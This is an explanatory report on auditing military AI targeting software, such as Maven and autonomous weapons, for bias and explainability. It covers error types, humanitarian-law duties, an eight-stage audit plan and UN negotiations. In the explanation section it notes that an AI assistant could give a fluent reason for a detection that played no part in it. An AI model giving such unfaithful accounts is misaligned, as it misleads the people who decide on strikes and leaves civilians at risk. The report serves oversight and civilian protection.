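# Explainability and bias auditing for AI software in armed drones and other military systems

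## The software, its errors, and what bias and explanation mean

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) software to find vehicles and people in drone and satellite imagery, to rank possible targets and to estimate who is near a planned strike. Some weapons use it to select and attack targets themselves. Most of this software learned its task from examples, so its errors depend on which examples the developers collected and how they labeled them. These errors can affect some groups of people more than others. A bias audit is a planned check, with recorded evidence, of whether this happens and what the consequences are. Explainability is how well people can find out why the software produced an output. An auditor who finds that a system wrongly marks men from one region more often than other men needs to know what in the images causes the errors. An officer looking at one marked person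 on a screen needs a reason to accept or reject the mark.

### Decision support systems and autonomous weapons

In targeting, a decision support system gives people information or recommendations, and people decide whether to attack. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It does this by comparing its sensor data with a target profile, the set of features it treats as signs of a lawful target.

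Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, place autonomous weapons and decision support software in a targeting cycle with four phases: setting goals, drawing up target lists, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons work only in the mission phase. Decision support software can be used in any phase, although its use for setting goals is probably still more of an ambition than a practice. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, distinguish software that organizes and presents data, software that forecasts what is likely to happen, and software that recommends a course of action. They note that many systems do several of these.

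If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it will attack that person unless something prevents it. A decision support system that makes the same mistake causes harm only if someone believes its output and acts on it. As safeguards for autonomous weapons, Blanchard and Bruun list limits that people set before launch on target types, duration and area, along with ways for an operator to intervene. Decision support depends instead on users being able to challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output. An audit of decision support therefore has to measure how people respond to the software as well as how often the software errs.

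Requiring human approval protects civilians only to the extent that the operator actually checks the target. In practice, the same system may operate with or without this approval. The US Patriot missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a detected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. An auditor therefore has to ask how the unit has configured it.

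Weapons that need no operator at this step also remain hard to build. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson described two US programs, one for an aerial drone that can launch from a ship and one for jet skis fitted with weapons and autonomous software. She said automatic target recognition on such drones has not been a success so far.

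### From a camera image to a recommended target

The US military's Maven Smart System is an example of how military AI software produces an output. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, uses "Maven" for the whole program, including the models that recognize objects. The Maven Smart System is the software, built by the data company Palantir, in which users see the results and act on them.

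Long before a mission, people label the trucks, ships and people in the images used to train a detection model. The model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the model's outputs on those images agree with the labels. What it can recognize afterwards depends on the images and labels. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, mentions millions of data labels in its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

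In use, a sensor captures an image, and no later step can use what the sensor missed. In the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson recounted that ocean spray on the lens of a small drone boat could make the algorithms lose track of a ship. The model turns the image into a location, a label and a score. The score measures how strongly the image matches what the model learned to associate with the label. It can be read as a probability only if somebody has checked that, for example, about 70 of every 100 detections scored at 70 percent are correct.

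In a civilian example, an aircraft-detection model from the mapping-software company Esri flagged an object just outside San Diego's airport with a score of 35 percent. An analyst looked closer and found a boat. The software reports only detections that score above a set threshold, so the threshold determines whether an analyst sees such an object at all. A threshold of 50 percent would have excluded the boat, along with every real aircraft that scored 35 percent. No threshold eliminates both false detections and missed aircraft, so someone has to decide which errors to accept and take responsibility for that decision.

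Maven's first algorithms, which the project tried out in Somalia, assessed each frame of video separately. They could detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next, so the marks flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using them. The team also had to choose between drawing a box around a person and placing a colored blob over them. Manson told Hendrix that a blob can hide what somebody has on their shoulder, which may be a weapon or something else. The choice of marker can therefore remove the detail an analyst needs to correct the software.

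Today's platform marks potential targets with yellow boxes and no-strike zones, such as civilian infrastructure, with blue boxes, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues. Users can validate or correct the label. When a user selects a detected target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons available nearby, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch its effects on the same screen, as CSIS describes from public demonstrations.

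Much of this happens inside a larger staff process, which Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes. Usually, intelligence staff first build a database of possible targets and a no-strike list, then specialists match weapons to targets, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the result into orders. A wrong target can therefore come from an old database entry rather than a model's detection, as seems to have happened with the school in Minab, Iran, that a US missile hit in February 2026.

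Images are also only one kind of input. Skynet, a US National Security Agency program, reportedly scored people in Pakistan on how closely their phone records resembled those of couriers for terrorist organizations. Phone use was a proxy, a measurable substitute for something that nobody could measure directly. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that such scores were probably only one part of identifying targets. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional attack built from technology in real use. In it, a man called Christo receives a risk score of seven out of ten because of his contacts, posts and movements. The system classifies everyone who scores seven or more as a member of the opposing army, even though almost the same evidence could have given Christo a six.

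### What is publicly known about Maven

Public figures give a rough idea of the Maven Smart System's scale. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version in 2024. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, credited the system with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war against Iran, or about 340 a day. An error rate of 1% would have meant 130 wrongful strikes, though the total does not show how many targets were first detected by a model and how many were already in a database.

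The speed comes partly from needing fewer people. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. NGA's director said in 2025 that the time between an object appearing and its detection as a potential target had fallen by 80 percent (Defense One, 2025). Manson also counted six points where humans act in the decision process that Maven's developers described in 2023 and 2024. With the software, computers replace humans at three of these points and a human moves into a supervisory role at another, but the commander still makes the final decision to strike.

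Accounts differ on what large language models, the technology behind chatbots, contribute. Defense One describes Anthropic's model Claude as a sophisticated interface that connects other modules and does not recommend targets. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that with Claude the platform can generate lists of targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. The two descriptions are consistent if other components find the targets and Claude helps to sort them. Sorting still matters for an audit because the order of a list affects which cases get a careful look. The government has since barred Anthropic from this work in a dispute over the company's limits on military use, so the model being audited may change.

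Public information is scarcest on the software's errors. NGA states that its models have improved to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but gives no test conditions, error rates or results for different groups of people. Average performance at that level could still hide large differences between groups. CSIS says the platform can speed up decisions without losing rigor, while Defense One concludes from the Minab strike that the platform produces targets faster than people can validate them. Neither supports its view with a measured misidentification rate.

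Even basic facts about who is responsible have become harder to find. The Pentagon office that runs the platform was renamed the Super Intelligence Office after a presidential order to replace the term "AI", and its website no longer lists most of its officials. In November 2026, spokespeople declined to confirm who directs the Maven Smart System program, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

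### Two tasks and four kinds of error

Maven has no published error counts, so the worked numbers here come from an invented system, an unarmed surveillance drone with a video camera. Its software finds people in the video and scores each from 0 to 1 on how closely they resemble the people labelers marked as fighters in the training footage. Anyone who scores 0.7 or higher gets a red box and the label "probable fighter". Everyone else the software detects gets a gray outline, and planners count the gray outlines to estimate how many civilians are nearby. An analyst reviews the red boxes and decides which to pass on to a commander. This drone classifier is a decision support system that both marks targets and detects civilians.

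A false positive is a report of something that is not there, and a false negative is a failure to report something that is there. How each error affects people on the ground depends on the task.

| Task | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Marking targets | Misidentification: the software marks a civilian, a civilian object or another protected person or object as a lawful target | Missed target: the software leaves a real fighter or military object unmarked |
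| Detecting civilians | False civilian: the software reports a civilian where there is none, for instance a shadow or a fighter | Missed civilian: the software fails to detect a civilian in or near the target area |

Misidentification can lead to an attack aimed at the wrong person. A civilian the software misses can die in an attack on somebody else because the planners believed no one else was there. A missed fighter may go on to kill soldiers or civilians, and a false report of a civilian may stop a lawful attack.

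The more dangerous error is a false positive when the software identifies fighters and a false negative when it detects people, so a cautious force moves the two thresholds in opposite directions. It raises the score needed to mark someone as a fighter with a red box, which spares civilians from misidentification but misses more fighters. It also lowers the score needed to report a person at all, so the software misses fewer civilians but counts some shadows as people. A single "accuracy" figure cannot show whether a system balances the errors well in either task.

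One mistake can also cause two errors. If the drone classifier puts a red box around a farmer, it marks him as a possible target and doesn't outline him in gray as a civilian, so the estimate of civilians nearby falls by one. If the software never detects a woman under a market awning, she gets neither a box nor an outline. An auditor who counts misidentifications will miss her, as will an audit that tests only target marking.

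### Bias and the intended preference for military targets

Bias here means a systematic and unfair tendency to treat some groups of people worse than others, usually unintentionally. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) proposes a similar definition, skewed performance that leads to "unjustifiably different behaviours". Under both definitions, an auditor can measure differences in a system's behaviour, but people have to argue about whether those differences are unfair or unjustified.

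If the drone classifier wrongly marks 5 of every 100 civilians, whatever their sex, age, home region or dress, it may be too inaccurate to use, but it is not biased between those groups. If it instead wrongly marks 2 of every 100 civilians in the towns and 8 of every 100 herders in the hills, its errors are skewed, and the herders face four times the risk. Whether that is unfair depends on the cause and on what the force could do about it. If the training footage showed hardly any herders with sticks over their shoulders, the developers could have collected more such footage, and leaving the herders with the extra risk seems hard to justify.

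A targeting system is supposed to treat people differently, since the rules of armed conflict allow attacks on fighters and protect civilians. Marking a mortar crew as a target more often than a family at a bus stop is intended behavior, not bias. Defense Magazine's *AI in Defense* defines an algorithm as biased when it favors or disadvantages groups based on militarily irrelevant characteristics.

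That test works for the mortar and, at the other extreme, for skin color, but it works less well for proxies. In the Airwars story, software classes four people loading trucks as "military-aged males" from their size and gait. The label is arguably relevant because most fighters are men of that age, but so are a great many civilians, and they cannot change that. A statistical link is therefore too weak a test on its own. It is better to ask how often civilians with the feature are marked compared with civilians without it, and whether conduct, such as firing a weapon, could have served instead.

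Skewed errors can originate outside the model. Blanchard and Bruun group the sources of bias into three categories: society; data processing and algorithm development; and use. Bias from use is easy to overlook. If a force uses the drone classifier over one community's villages every day and over another's once a month, the first community will suffer more misidentifications even if the error rates are identical. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, expect bias to take more complex and subtle forms than policy debates assume.

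### Explanation and disclosure

An explanation is information that a particular person can use to understand why the software gave a particular output, or how it behaves in general. Suppose the drone classifier gives a man a score of 0.83. An explanation of that output might show that the long object on his shoulder raised the score most, and that without it he would have scored 0.4 and received no red box. The analyst can then look at the object again and may see that it is a shovel.

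An explanation of the software's general behavior might show that long objects raise scores across thousands of clips, that shovels do so nearly as much as rifles, and that the effect grows at dusk. Auditors need this kind of explanation because bias is a pattern across groups, which no single case can reveal. It is less useful to an analyst who has to judge whether the man on the screen is carrying a rifle.

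Disclosing data and design lets an outsider see where the training footage came from, who labeled it, which version of the model was running and who set the threshold at 0.7. An auditor can then find gaps, such as the missing herders, before running any test. But someone who has all the footage and every number in the model may still be unable to say why this man scored 0.83. Blanchard and Bruun use the common term "black box" issue for both this opacity and the shortage of methods to establish when and how such systems fail.

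Provenance, the record of the sources and processing steps behind an output, is close to disclosure. Manson has heard the argument that systems like Maven could make the military more accountable because every piece of data carries a traceable tag. Provenance can show that a detection relied on a three-year-old map, but not how much weight the model gave to one part of an image. It also explains very little to a reader who has no time to use it. In the Airwars story, the system logs the pieces of evidence behind Christo's score, but the analyst has three minutes to review them all and skips some.

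An explanation can also be clear, quick to read and wrong. A faithful explanation gives the factors that drove the output, whether or not it sounds convincing. This distinction matters in practice when a language model answers questions about another system's output. CSIS describes a Palantir example in which one AI system detects objects and an AI assistant answers questions about the detections in ordinary language. If a user asked why an object was marked, such an assistant could give a fluent reason that played no part in the detection, because a different model detected the object.

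## Turning legal duties into audit questions for each stage

Several rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight, depend on telling civilians and fighters apart. Software that does this worse for some civilians than for others can lead a force to break those rules, even though none of them uses the word "bias". The central rules are distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. States set them out in 1977 in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and as customary law they also bind parties to a conflict that never joined the Protocol.

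### What the three rules require an auditor to ask

Under the principle of distinction, a force may attack only military objectives, combatants, and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. It may not attack people who have surrendered or whose wounds keep them from fighting. Where an armed group wears no uniforms, a person's status depends mainly on behavior and role. For the drone classifier introduced above, the auditor therefore asks what percentage of each civilian group gets a red box, and which features lead the classifier to assign it.

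The auditor also has to ask whether the software recognizes surrender as local people express it. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes a scenario that experts discussed at a workshop for the report. A loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, held its fire when it detected arms raised above the head. Several participants objected that people in some cultures surrender differently, and the report adds that training data contain few examples of surrender of any kind. The participants broadly agreed that using a weapon against people would be unlawful if its designers had not prepared it for such differences.

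The risk of bias in classifying a building or other object depends largely on why it counts as military. A tank is a military objective by nature, while a house becomes one only through its use, for instance as a command post. To classify the house, software has to infer its use from the movements of people around it, and it may misclassify a religious gathering as enemy activity. An auditor should therefore expect more bias in a target profile for command posts than in one for tanks.

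The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Lawyers and engineers widely agree that people cannot hand this judgment to a weapon. Decision support software can still supply parts of it, such as the number of civilians nearby. For proportionality, missed civilians matter more than misidentification.

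Suppose the drone classifier detects 90 percent of the men in a market but only 60 percent of the women, because more of the women sit under awnings. If planners see gray outlines around nine men and six women, they count 15 civilians, but there are probably 20, ten of each. Planners who know that the software detects 75 percent of people on average can correct the total to 20. The same correction fails at a clinic with similar awnings where everyone is a woman. If the software outlines six people, the corrected total is eight, but there are probably ten. The auditor therefore has to ask how much the software undercounts each group, and whether planners have those figures when they estimate the harm.

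Software that relies on prewar data may also miss a growing part of the population. SIPRI reports that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 percent in peacetime to as much as 30 percent during a conflict.

The principle of precautions requires a force to take constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. An auditor examining precautions looks at what people did as well as error rates. Did anyone look for unequal errors before the software went into use? What did they change when they found some? Does the analyst have a second source, and enough time, to check a red box before passing it on?

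### How unaddressed bias can breach the law without intent

Bruun and Bo argue in their SIPRI report that measures against bias may be legally required as well as good practice. They start from the duty of constant care, which applies throughout the planning of operations as well as when someone fires. It requires positive steps to protect civilians, and a negligent failure to take reasonable steps can breach it even if nobody intended harm. A force may therefore have broken the law if it could reasonably have foreseen that its software would make more errors about some civilians and did nothing about it.

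The drone classifier wrongly marks the hill herders four times as often as townspeople, and the legal argument depends on what the force knew or should have known. If a test had shown the gap, a commander who kept using the software in the hills without extra checks would have little defense. If nobody ran the test, the force might say it did not know, but that defense is weak where herders obviously live in the area and the training footage shows hardly any. Under a negligence standard, a force gains little by avoiding tests so that it won't know the results.

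The weakest step in the argument is extending the duty back to the design of the software. SIPRI writes only that precautions "arguably" include care over training data and proxies, and notes that the standard of care is itself partly in dispute. The meaning of "feasible" is also open to argument. A force may be unable to collect footage of herders in a valley that the enemy controls, but still be able to check every red box there against a second source. The argument is strongest when the auditor can point to a particular step that the force could have taken and didn't.

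A breach by the state is also different from a crime by a person. Yang (2025), in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, points out that war crimes require a mental element, typically knowledge that the result will follow or at least acceptance of the risk. An analyst who trusts a biased output in good faith will usually lack this mental element. According to SIPRI, users who act on a flawed recommendation without considering possible bias and verifying the target breach the duty of precautions, not the principle of distinction. An audit report should therefore record what each person knew and when, and leave the question of guilt to others.

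### How much freedom states have over target profiles

Some legal experts think states have wide discretion in deciding which features identify a target. The law does not explicitly forbid using identity markers to pick out combatants in a conflict between states, nor does it list permitted features. On this view, an auditor who objects to "adult male" as one feature among many is criticizing a choice that the law leaves to the military.

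Others reply that distinction requires an individual assessment in context, which a very general profile cannot provide. SIPRI accepts that the discretion exists but says it does not cover unreasonable criteria that lead to foreseeable and systematic errors. The two camps will still disagree about profiles with moderate error rates, but an auditor can apply this limit to each feature in a profile. The auditor can ask the force to explain how the feature is linked to military status or conduct, and then measure how many more civilians the software marks because of it. If removing "walks in a group" from the drone classifier would halve the number of herders wrongly marked and still identify almost all the real fighters, the feature is hard to call reasonable.

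### Whether the ban on adverse distinction covers targeting

The prohibition of adverse distinction is the rule closest to an explicit ban on bias. It forbids unfavorable treatment on grounds such as race, religion, sex, political opinion or "any other similar criteria". Lawyers agree that it protects people in a party's power, such as prisoners of war, but disagree about whether it also governs attacks on people the party does not hold. Some states and experts have said it does, though most states have not addressed the question.

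The rule covers indirect discrimination as well as direct. Denying food to some prisoners because of their sexual orientation is direct discrimination. Serving every prisoner the same meal, regardless of religious dietary rules, is indirect. Biased software usually resembles the identical meals, since the same model and threshold apply to everyone and the harm falls unequally. SIPRI draws on human rights law for a test of whether a distinction is arbitrary, and therefore forbidden. All four of these conditions have to hold:

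1. The distinction leads to treatment that is unfavorable to the people concerned.
2. Those people are in a situation relevantly similar to that of others who receive better treatment.
3. The difference rests on an identifiable status or characteristic, such as gender, race or age.
4. The difference has no objective and reasonable justification.

The herders clearly meet the first condition, because they face four times the risk. They meet the second if they are compared with civilians whom the drone filmed under similar conditions, so an auditor has to match the groups for height, light and distance first. Herding is an occupation, so the third condition may depend on whether most herders belong to one ethnic group or whether the occupation counts as a similar criterion. Most of the argument would be about the fourth condition. A force that had tried and failed to film more herders would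 have a better justification than one that had never tried.

If the ban covers targeting, a gap between groups is itself a legal problem, and the force would have to justify it even if the software were accurate on average and each attack satisfied the other rules. If it does not, the gap is still evidence about precautions, and the auditor asks whether the force could have reduced the harm. SIPRI argues that states have a duty to prevent discriminatory effects in either case, because they must take constant care and minimize harm to civilians.

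The answer could also affect the remedy. A developer could close the herders' gap by making the software worse for townspeople, so that it wrongly marked 8 in every 100 people in each group. A test of equal treatment alone would show no difference. The duty of precautions rules this out, since more civilians would be at risk and nobody would be safer. Auditors should therefore report each group's error rate alongside the gap, and reject any fix that narrows the gap by raising the better-protected group's error rate.

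### What a weapons review covers, and when to repeat it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Protocol does not set a procedure, and Yang describes the duty as an obligation of conduct that leaves states some discretion in how they carry it out. According to Yang, it remains open whether the review must cover later versions as well as the prototype, whether it extends to software and training data as well as hardware, and whether a conflict with some other branch of international law is enough for a weapon to fail.

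A reviewer who looks only at the hardware will learn almost nothing about bias. Whether a drone is lawful can depend on its software's model and threshold. SIPRI recommends using weapons reviews to check whether the data represent the people in the intended area and to test for discriminatory outputs across demographic groups. To do this, reviewers need to see the data or at least run the software on independent test footage.

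Article 36 leaves it unclear whether decision support software needs a review. A program that only displays information to a person is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, and a state could exclude it on that ground. But the article also covers means and methods of warfare. If a force routinely chooses targets from a ranked list, the software that ranks them is arguably part of its method of attack. The stronger, practical reason for review is that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to an attack however the software is classified, so the force needs the same information about errors in either case. It can carry out an equivalent examination even if it does not call it an Article 36 review.

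Updates are a harder problem for software than for artillery, because a supplier can change a model every few weeks. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), has the most detailed published wording on this. It calls for a review of further developments or modifications that significantly affect how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. At the group's final session, neither Russia nor Pakistan disputed that a major change needs review. Russia wanted to delete the paragraph, saying that a legal review already includes this step, while Pakistan wanted to keep it, arguing that it matters more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. Both statements are in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*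 (2026).

"Significant" needs to be defined before the first update. Lowering the drone classifier's threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 doesn't change the model, but the software now draws a red box around everyone who scores between those figures. A sensible rule is to reopen the review after any change to the model, its training data, the threshold, the target profile, the sensor or the step at which a person approves the output. For minor updates, reviewers can first rerun the original tests for each group, then reopen the full review if any group's error rate has risen by more than a margin agreed in advance.

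The draft refers only to changes in the system, but an unchanged system can also become less accurate when its surroundings change. If the force moves the drone from the plains to the mountains, the same model has to process different clothing, animals and shadows. A move to a new area or population should therefore reopen the review too.

### A plan in eight stages

The table arranges these duties in a sequence of stages. Each stage has a named person who can halt the project, because even widely noticed problems tend to reach the field when nobody is required to act on them. Halting the project may mean returning to an earlier stage, narrowing the permitted use or abandoning the system.

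| Stage | Question | Evidence | Responsible person | Result that stops the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which decision will the software inform or make, about whom and where? | Statement of use, reason for each feature in the target profile, list of civilian groups in the area | Officer who requests the system, with a legal adviser | Nobody can link a feature to military status or conduct |
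| Data | Do the images and labels cover the people, places and seasons of the intended use? | Provenance records, counts for each group, labeling instructions | Head of data at the developer | A group that lives in the area is missing, or the supplier refuses access needed for checks |
| Model | How often does the software misidentify or miss civilians in each group? | Results on footage that developers never used, at the threshold planned for operations | Test leader who is independent of the developer | A group's error rate exceeds the limit, or there are too few examples to tell |
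| Explanation | Can auditors and users learn what really drove an output? | Tests that change or remove parts of the input and compare the explanation with the effect | Technical auditor | Explanations do not match the model's behavior, or they reveal reliance on an unjustified feature |
| Operators | Do people catch the software's errors about each group in the time they will have? | Trials with deliberately inserted errors, review times, rates of correction | Leader of user trials | Operators accept more of the inserted errors than the limit allows |
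| Approval | Can the force use the system lawfully, and within which limits? | Weapons review or equivalent, complete audit file, written objections | Official who authorizes fielding | A failure from an earlier stage remains open, or the unit cannot enforce the limits |
| Use | Do the software, area and population still match the tests? | Log of versions and thresholds, samples of outputs, checks for drift | Commander of the unit | The unit finds an unreviewed change, or a group's errors exceed the limit |
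| Incident | Did a biased error contribute to the harm, and could it happen again? | Saved inputs and outputs, operators' actions, reports from people outside the force | Investigator outside the chain of command for the strike | The investigator cannot rule out a repeatable error, so the force suspends that use |

The limits have to be in writing before the tests begin, or the people running the project will be tempted to adjust them to fit the results. Suppose the limit for the drone classifier is 3 wrongly marked civilians in every 100, for every group. If it wrongly marks 2 in 100 townspeople and 8 in 100 herders, it exceeds the limit for herders. But if herders make up a tenth of the civilians and townspeople the rest, the average is 2.6 in 100, and an audit that checked only the average would let the system pass.

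The official who chooses the number 3 has to defend it, because the law does not set it. The defense should compare the software with the alternatives, such as analysts working without it, and explain what a wrong mark is likely to lead to. More errors are acceptable when a red box starts a week of surveillance than when it starts a ten-minute strike process.

Limiting what a system may target at the purpose stage can make the later stages much easier to audit. ICRC (2026), a working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to military objectives by nature, such as tanks. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted also favored the second restriction as a way to limit the consequences of bias. An auditor would then have far fewer judgments about human behavior to test, but would still need to check whether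 the system misses civilians near a tank.

### How the plan compares with earlier schemes

Katherine Chandler's *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, a 2021 study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), traces gender bias from data collection through training and evaluation to use. Chandler recommends gender-based reviews in which a military force sets out how a system represents and responds to gender, and how the force will reduce any resulting harm. Such a review is likely to examine gender more thoroughly than a general audit would. Auditors can use the same method for age, ethnicity or disability, and should also examine groups defined by more than one characteristic, such as older women.

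IEEE 7003-2024, a standard on algorithmic bias from the engineering association IEEE, is meant for software in any sector. Developers who follow it keep a "bias profile", which records their decisions about bias over the system's life. They also identify early who the system may affect and watch for drift after release. The bias profile would fit well in the audit file at the approval stage. The standard was not designed around the law of armed conflict, so an auditor has to add the legal questions about distinction, proportionality and precautions.

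The 2024 working paper *Addressing bias in autonomous weapons*, by Austria and other states, brought that legal link into the UN talks. According to SIPRI, these states warned that bias could produce inaccurate assessments in targeting, which makes bias a matter of legal compliance. For the development stage, SIPRI itself calls for representative data, openness about that data, and testing. For the use stage, it calls for limits on autonomous weapons and cross-checking of decision support outputs. It also warns that collecting more detailed data about a local population can mean more surveillance of it.

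The GGE's December 2025 draft matches the table most closely. It includes legal reviews, realistic simulations, operator training, and measures against automation bias and unintended bias, "including bias in data sets". It also requires internal mechanisms to investigate incidents. Only the explanation stage has no clear counterpart in the draft, and the nearest is a call for "understandable human-machine interfaces". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots doubts that realistic simulations can reliably test complex systems, and thinks they give useful indications only for simpler, deterministic ones. If that is right, an auditor can conclude less from a complex system's pass at the model stage, and the system needs closer monitoring in its first months of use.

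The draft assigns almost every task to "States", and neither it nor SIPRI's scheme specifies which results should stop a project. Some buyers already have a firm reason to reject a system. Several government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy one if they could not see its training data, though SIPRI could not establish how many states share that position.

### What the UN talks had settled by late 2026

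The GGE works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. The group's December 2025 draft included the measures on bias but not explainability. By its final session, from August 31 to September 4, 2026, the chair had proposed text calling for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to preserve these requirements and the references to bias.

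Russia objected that the terms were undefined and that nobody had explained how they would work in practice, and it offered to help define them. Pakistan answered that each had its own purpose: people need predictability and reliability to judge in advance whether using a system will be lawful, and investigators need traceability and explainability to establish afterwards what happened and who was responsible. Russia's complaint has some merit, since explainability can mean anything from a heat map to a full account of a model's behavior. That is a reason to state who needs which explanation for which decision, which an audit has to do anyway.

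Another United Nations transcript records that, the day before the group adopted its final report, Chile regretted that the latest draft no longer put explainability on a par with the other three terms. Peru welcomed the same draft's provisions on unintended bias and automation bias. The group adopted the report by consensus on September 4, and the chair described its measures to reduce risk as resting on a requirement that people can understand a system's use and anticipated effects. But the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had brought in many changes at the last minute. The wording of the earlier drafts is therefore an unreliable guide to what states finally accepted.

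The group's work concerns autonomous weapons, so it also leaves out much of the software an auditor may encounter, such as decision support systems. Shortly before the adoption, the chair put on record that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its main purpose. If a weapon has both a manual and an automatic mode, normally keeping it in manual mode would therefore not take it outside the definition.

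The group had recommended that the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, held in November 2026, endorse its elements and agree on future work. Most participating governments wanted to negotiate a binding treaty, but Russia and the United States opposed this. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) recounts that delegates replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" in the last night's drafts and removed a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and that states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding.

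The talks had produced no binding rule on bias or explainability by the end of 2026, so an auditor still has to rely on the existing law of armed conflict. Access to evidence is a separate problem. Before the group's report was adopted in September, Turkey stated for the United Nations record that nothing in it should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. Turkey also said that, as it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, it would conduct legal reviews only according to its own obligations. A force that wants to inspect a supplier's data needs to secure that right in the purchase contract.

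## Tracing how bias could lead to attacks on the wrong people

At the purpose stage, before any testing, an auditor should list the possible harms from each intended use of the software, including the groups at risk, the proxy involved, the expected error and the steps that lead from the error to an attack. The list has to come first because a test reveals errors only about people who appear in it. If nobody thought of wheelchair users, the test footage probably contains none, and the software can pass without having processed an image of one. The list also records what the force could foresee, which is relevant to whether it met its duty of precautions.

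### Two routes from a wrong output to civilian deaths

SIPRI describes two ways that bias in targeting can harm people. The system can misidentify someone as a target, or it can fail to detect civilians. Listing the steps that lead to each error shows where a person could still prevent the harm.

Armed celebrations are one of SIPRI's examples of misidentification. In some communities, men fire guns into the air at festivities or go hunting in armed groups. Suppose the people who labeled the drone classifier's training footage marked groups of young men with weapons as fighters. The software then puts red boxes around wedding guests. The analyst looks closely, sees real rifles and passes the boxes on, and a commander approves a strike. The analyst's check fails because it only confirms that the men are armed, while the software's mistake was to treat armed men as fighters. A calendar of local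 festivals or a call to somebody who knows the village might expose that mistake, but a sharper camera would not.

The other route often starts when planners estimate how many people are present. If they count active phones, they miss anyone without one. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a tool that the Israeli military used to follow the evacuation of northern Gaza by tracking more than a million phones. Israeli officers told journalists that the tool informed decisions about which actions the military could take in an area and with which weapons. But location data from cell towers is imprecise. Israel had also cut the power lines to Gaza, so many people could not charge their phones and could appear to have left when they were still there.

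In May 2024 Human Rights Watch also found data that the Israeli military had apparently put online by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used the data for, or document when and where it used the phone tool. The case therefore shows how the military could plausibly have missed civilians, but does not link this to a particular strike.

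### Drawing up the list

The table shows what such a list might contain. Most of the groups and proxies come from SIPRI's examples, but the migrant workers and the steps to harm were added here as illustrations.

| Intended use | Group at risk | Proxy | Expected error | Route to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find members of an armed group in phone records | Migrant workers and others who rely on prepaid phones | Use of a prepaid phone | Misidentification | A high score puts a worker on a target list |
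| Find fighters in drone video | Hunters and wedding guests | Men carrying weapons in a group | Misidentification | The analyst sees real rifles and passes the mark on |
| Hold fire when someone surrenders | People who signal surrender in another way | Both arms above the head | Misidentification | The weapon continues its attack on a protected person |
| Warn troops of threatening behavior | People with sensory, intellectual or psychosocial impairments | Shouting, or no response to a call | Misidentification | Soldiers take a deaf man's silence for defiance and shoot |
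| Count people near a target in video | Wheelchair users | Body shapes common in the training images | Missed civilian | Planners underestimate the harm and approve the strike |
| Check from phone signals whether an area is empty | People without a phone, network or power | Active phones | Missed civilian | Planners treat the area as empty |

The proxy column takes the most work. For every feature in the target profile, the auditor asks who else shows it, and for what innocent reason. Engineers can rarely answer that for a place they have never visited, so SIPRI suggests bringing in gender and cultural advisers who know the area. Aid workers and former residents could also help. For the surrender row, the auditor should also consider people a cultural adviser would not mention, such as a wounded fighter who can lift only one arm.

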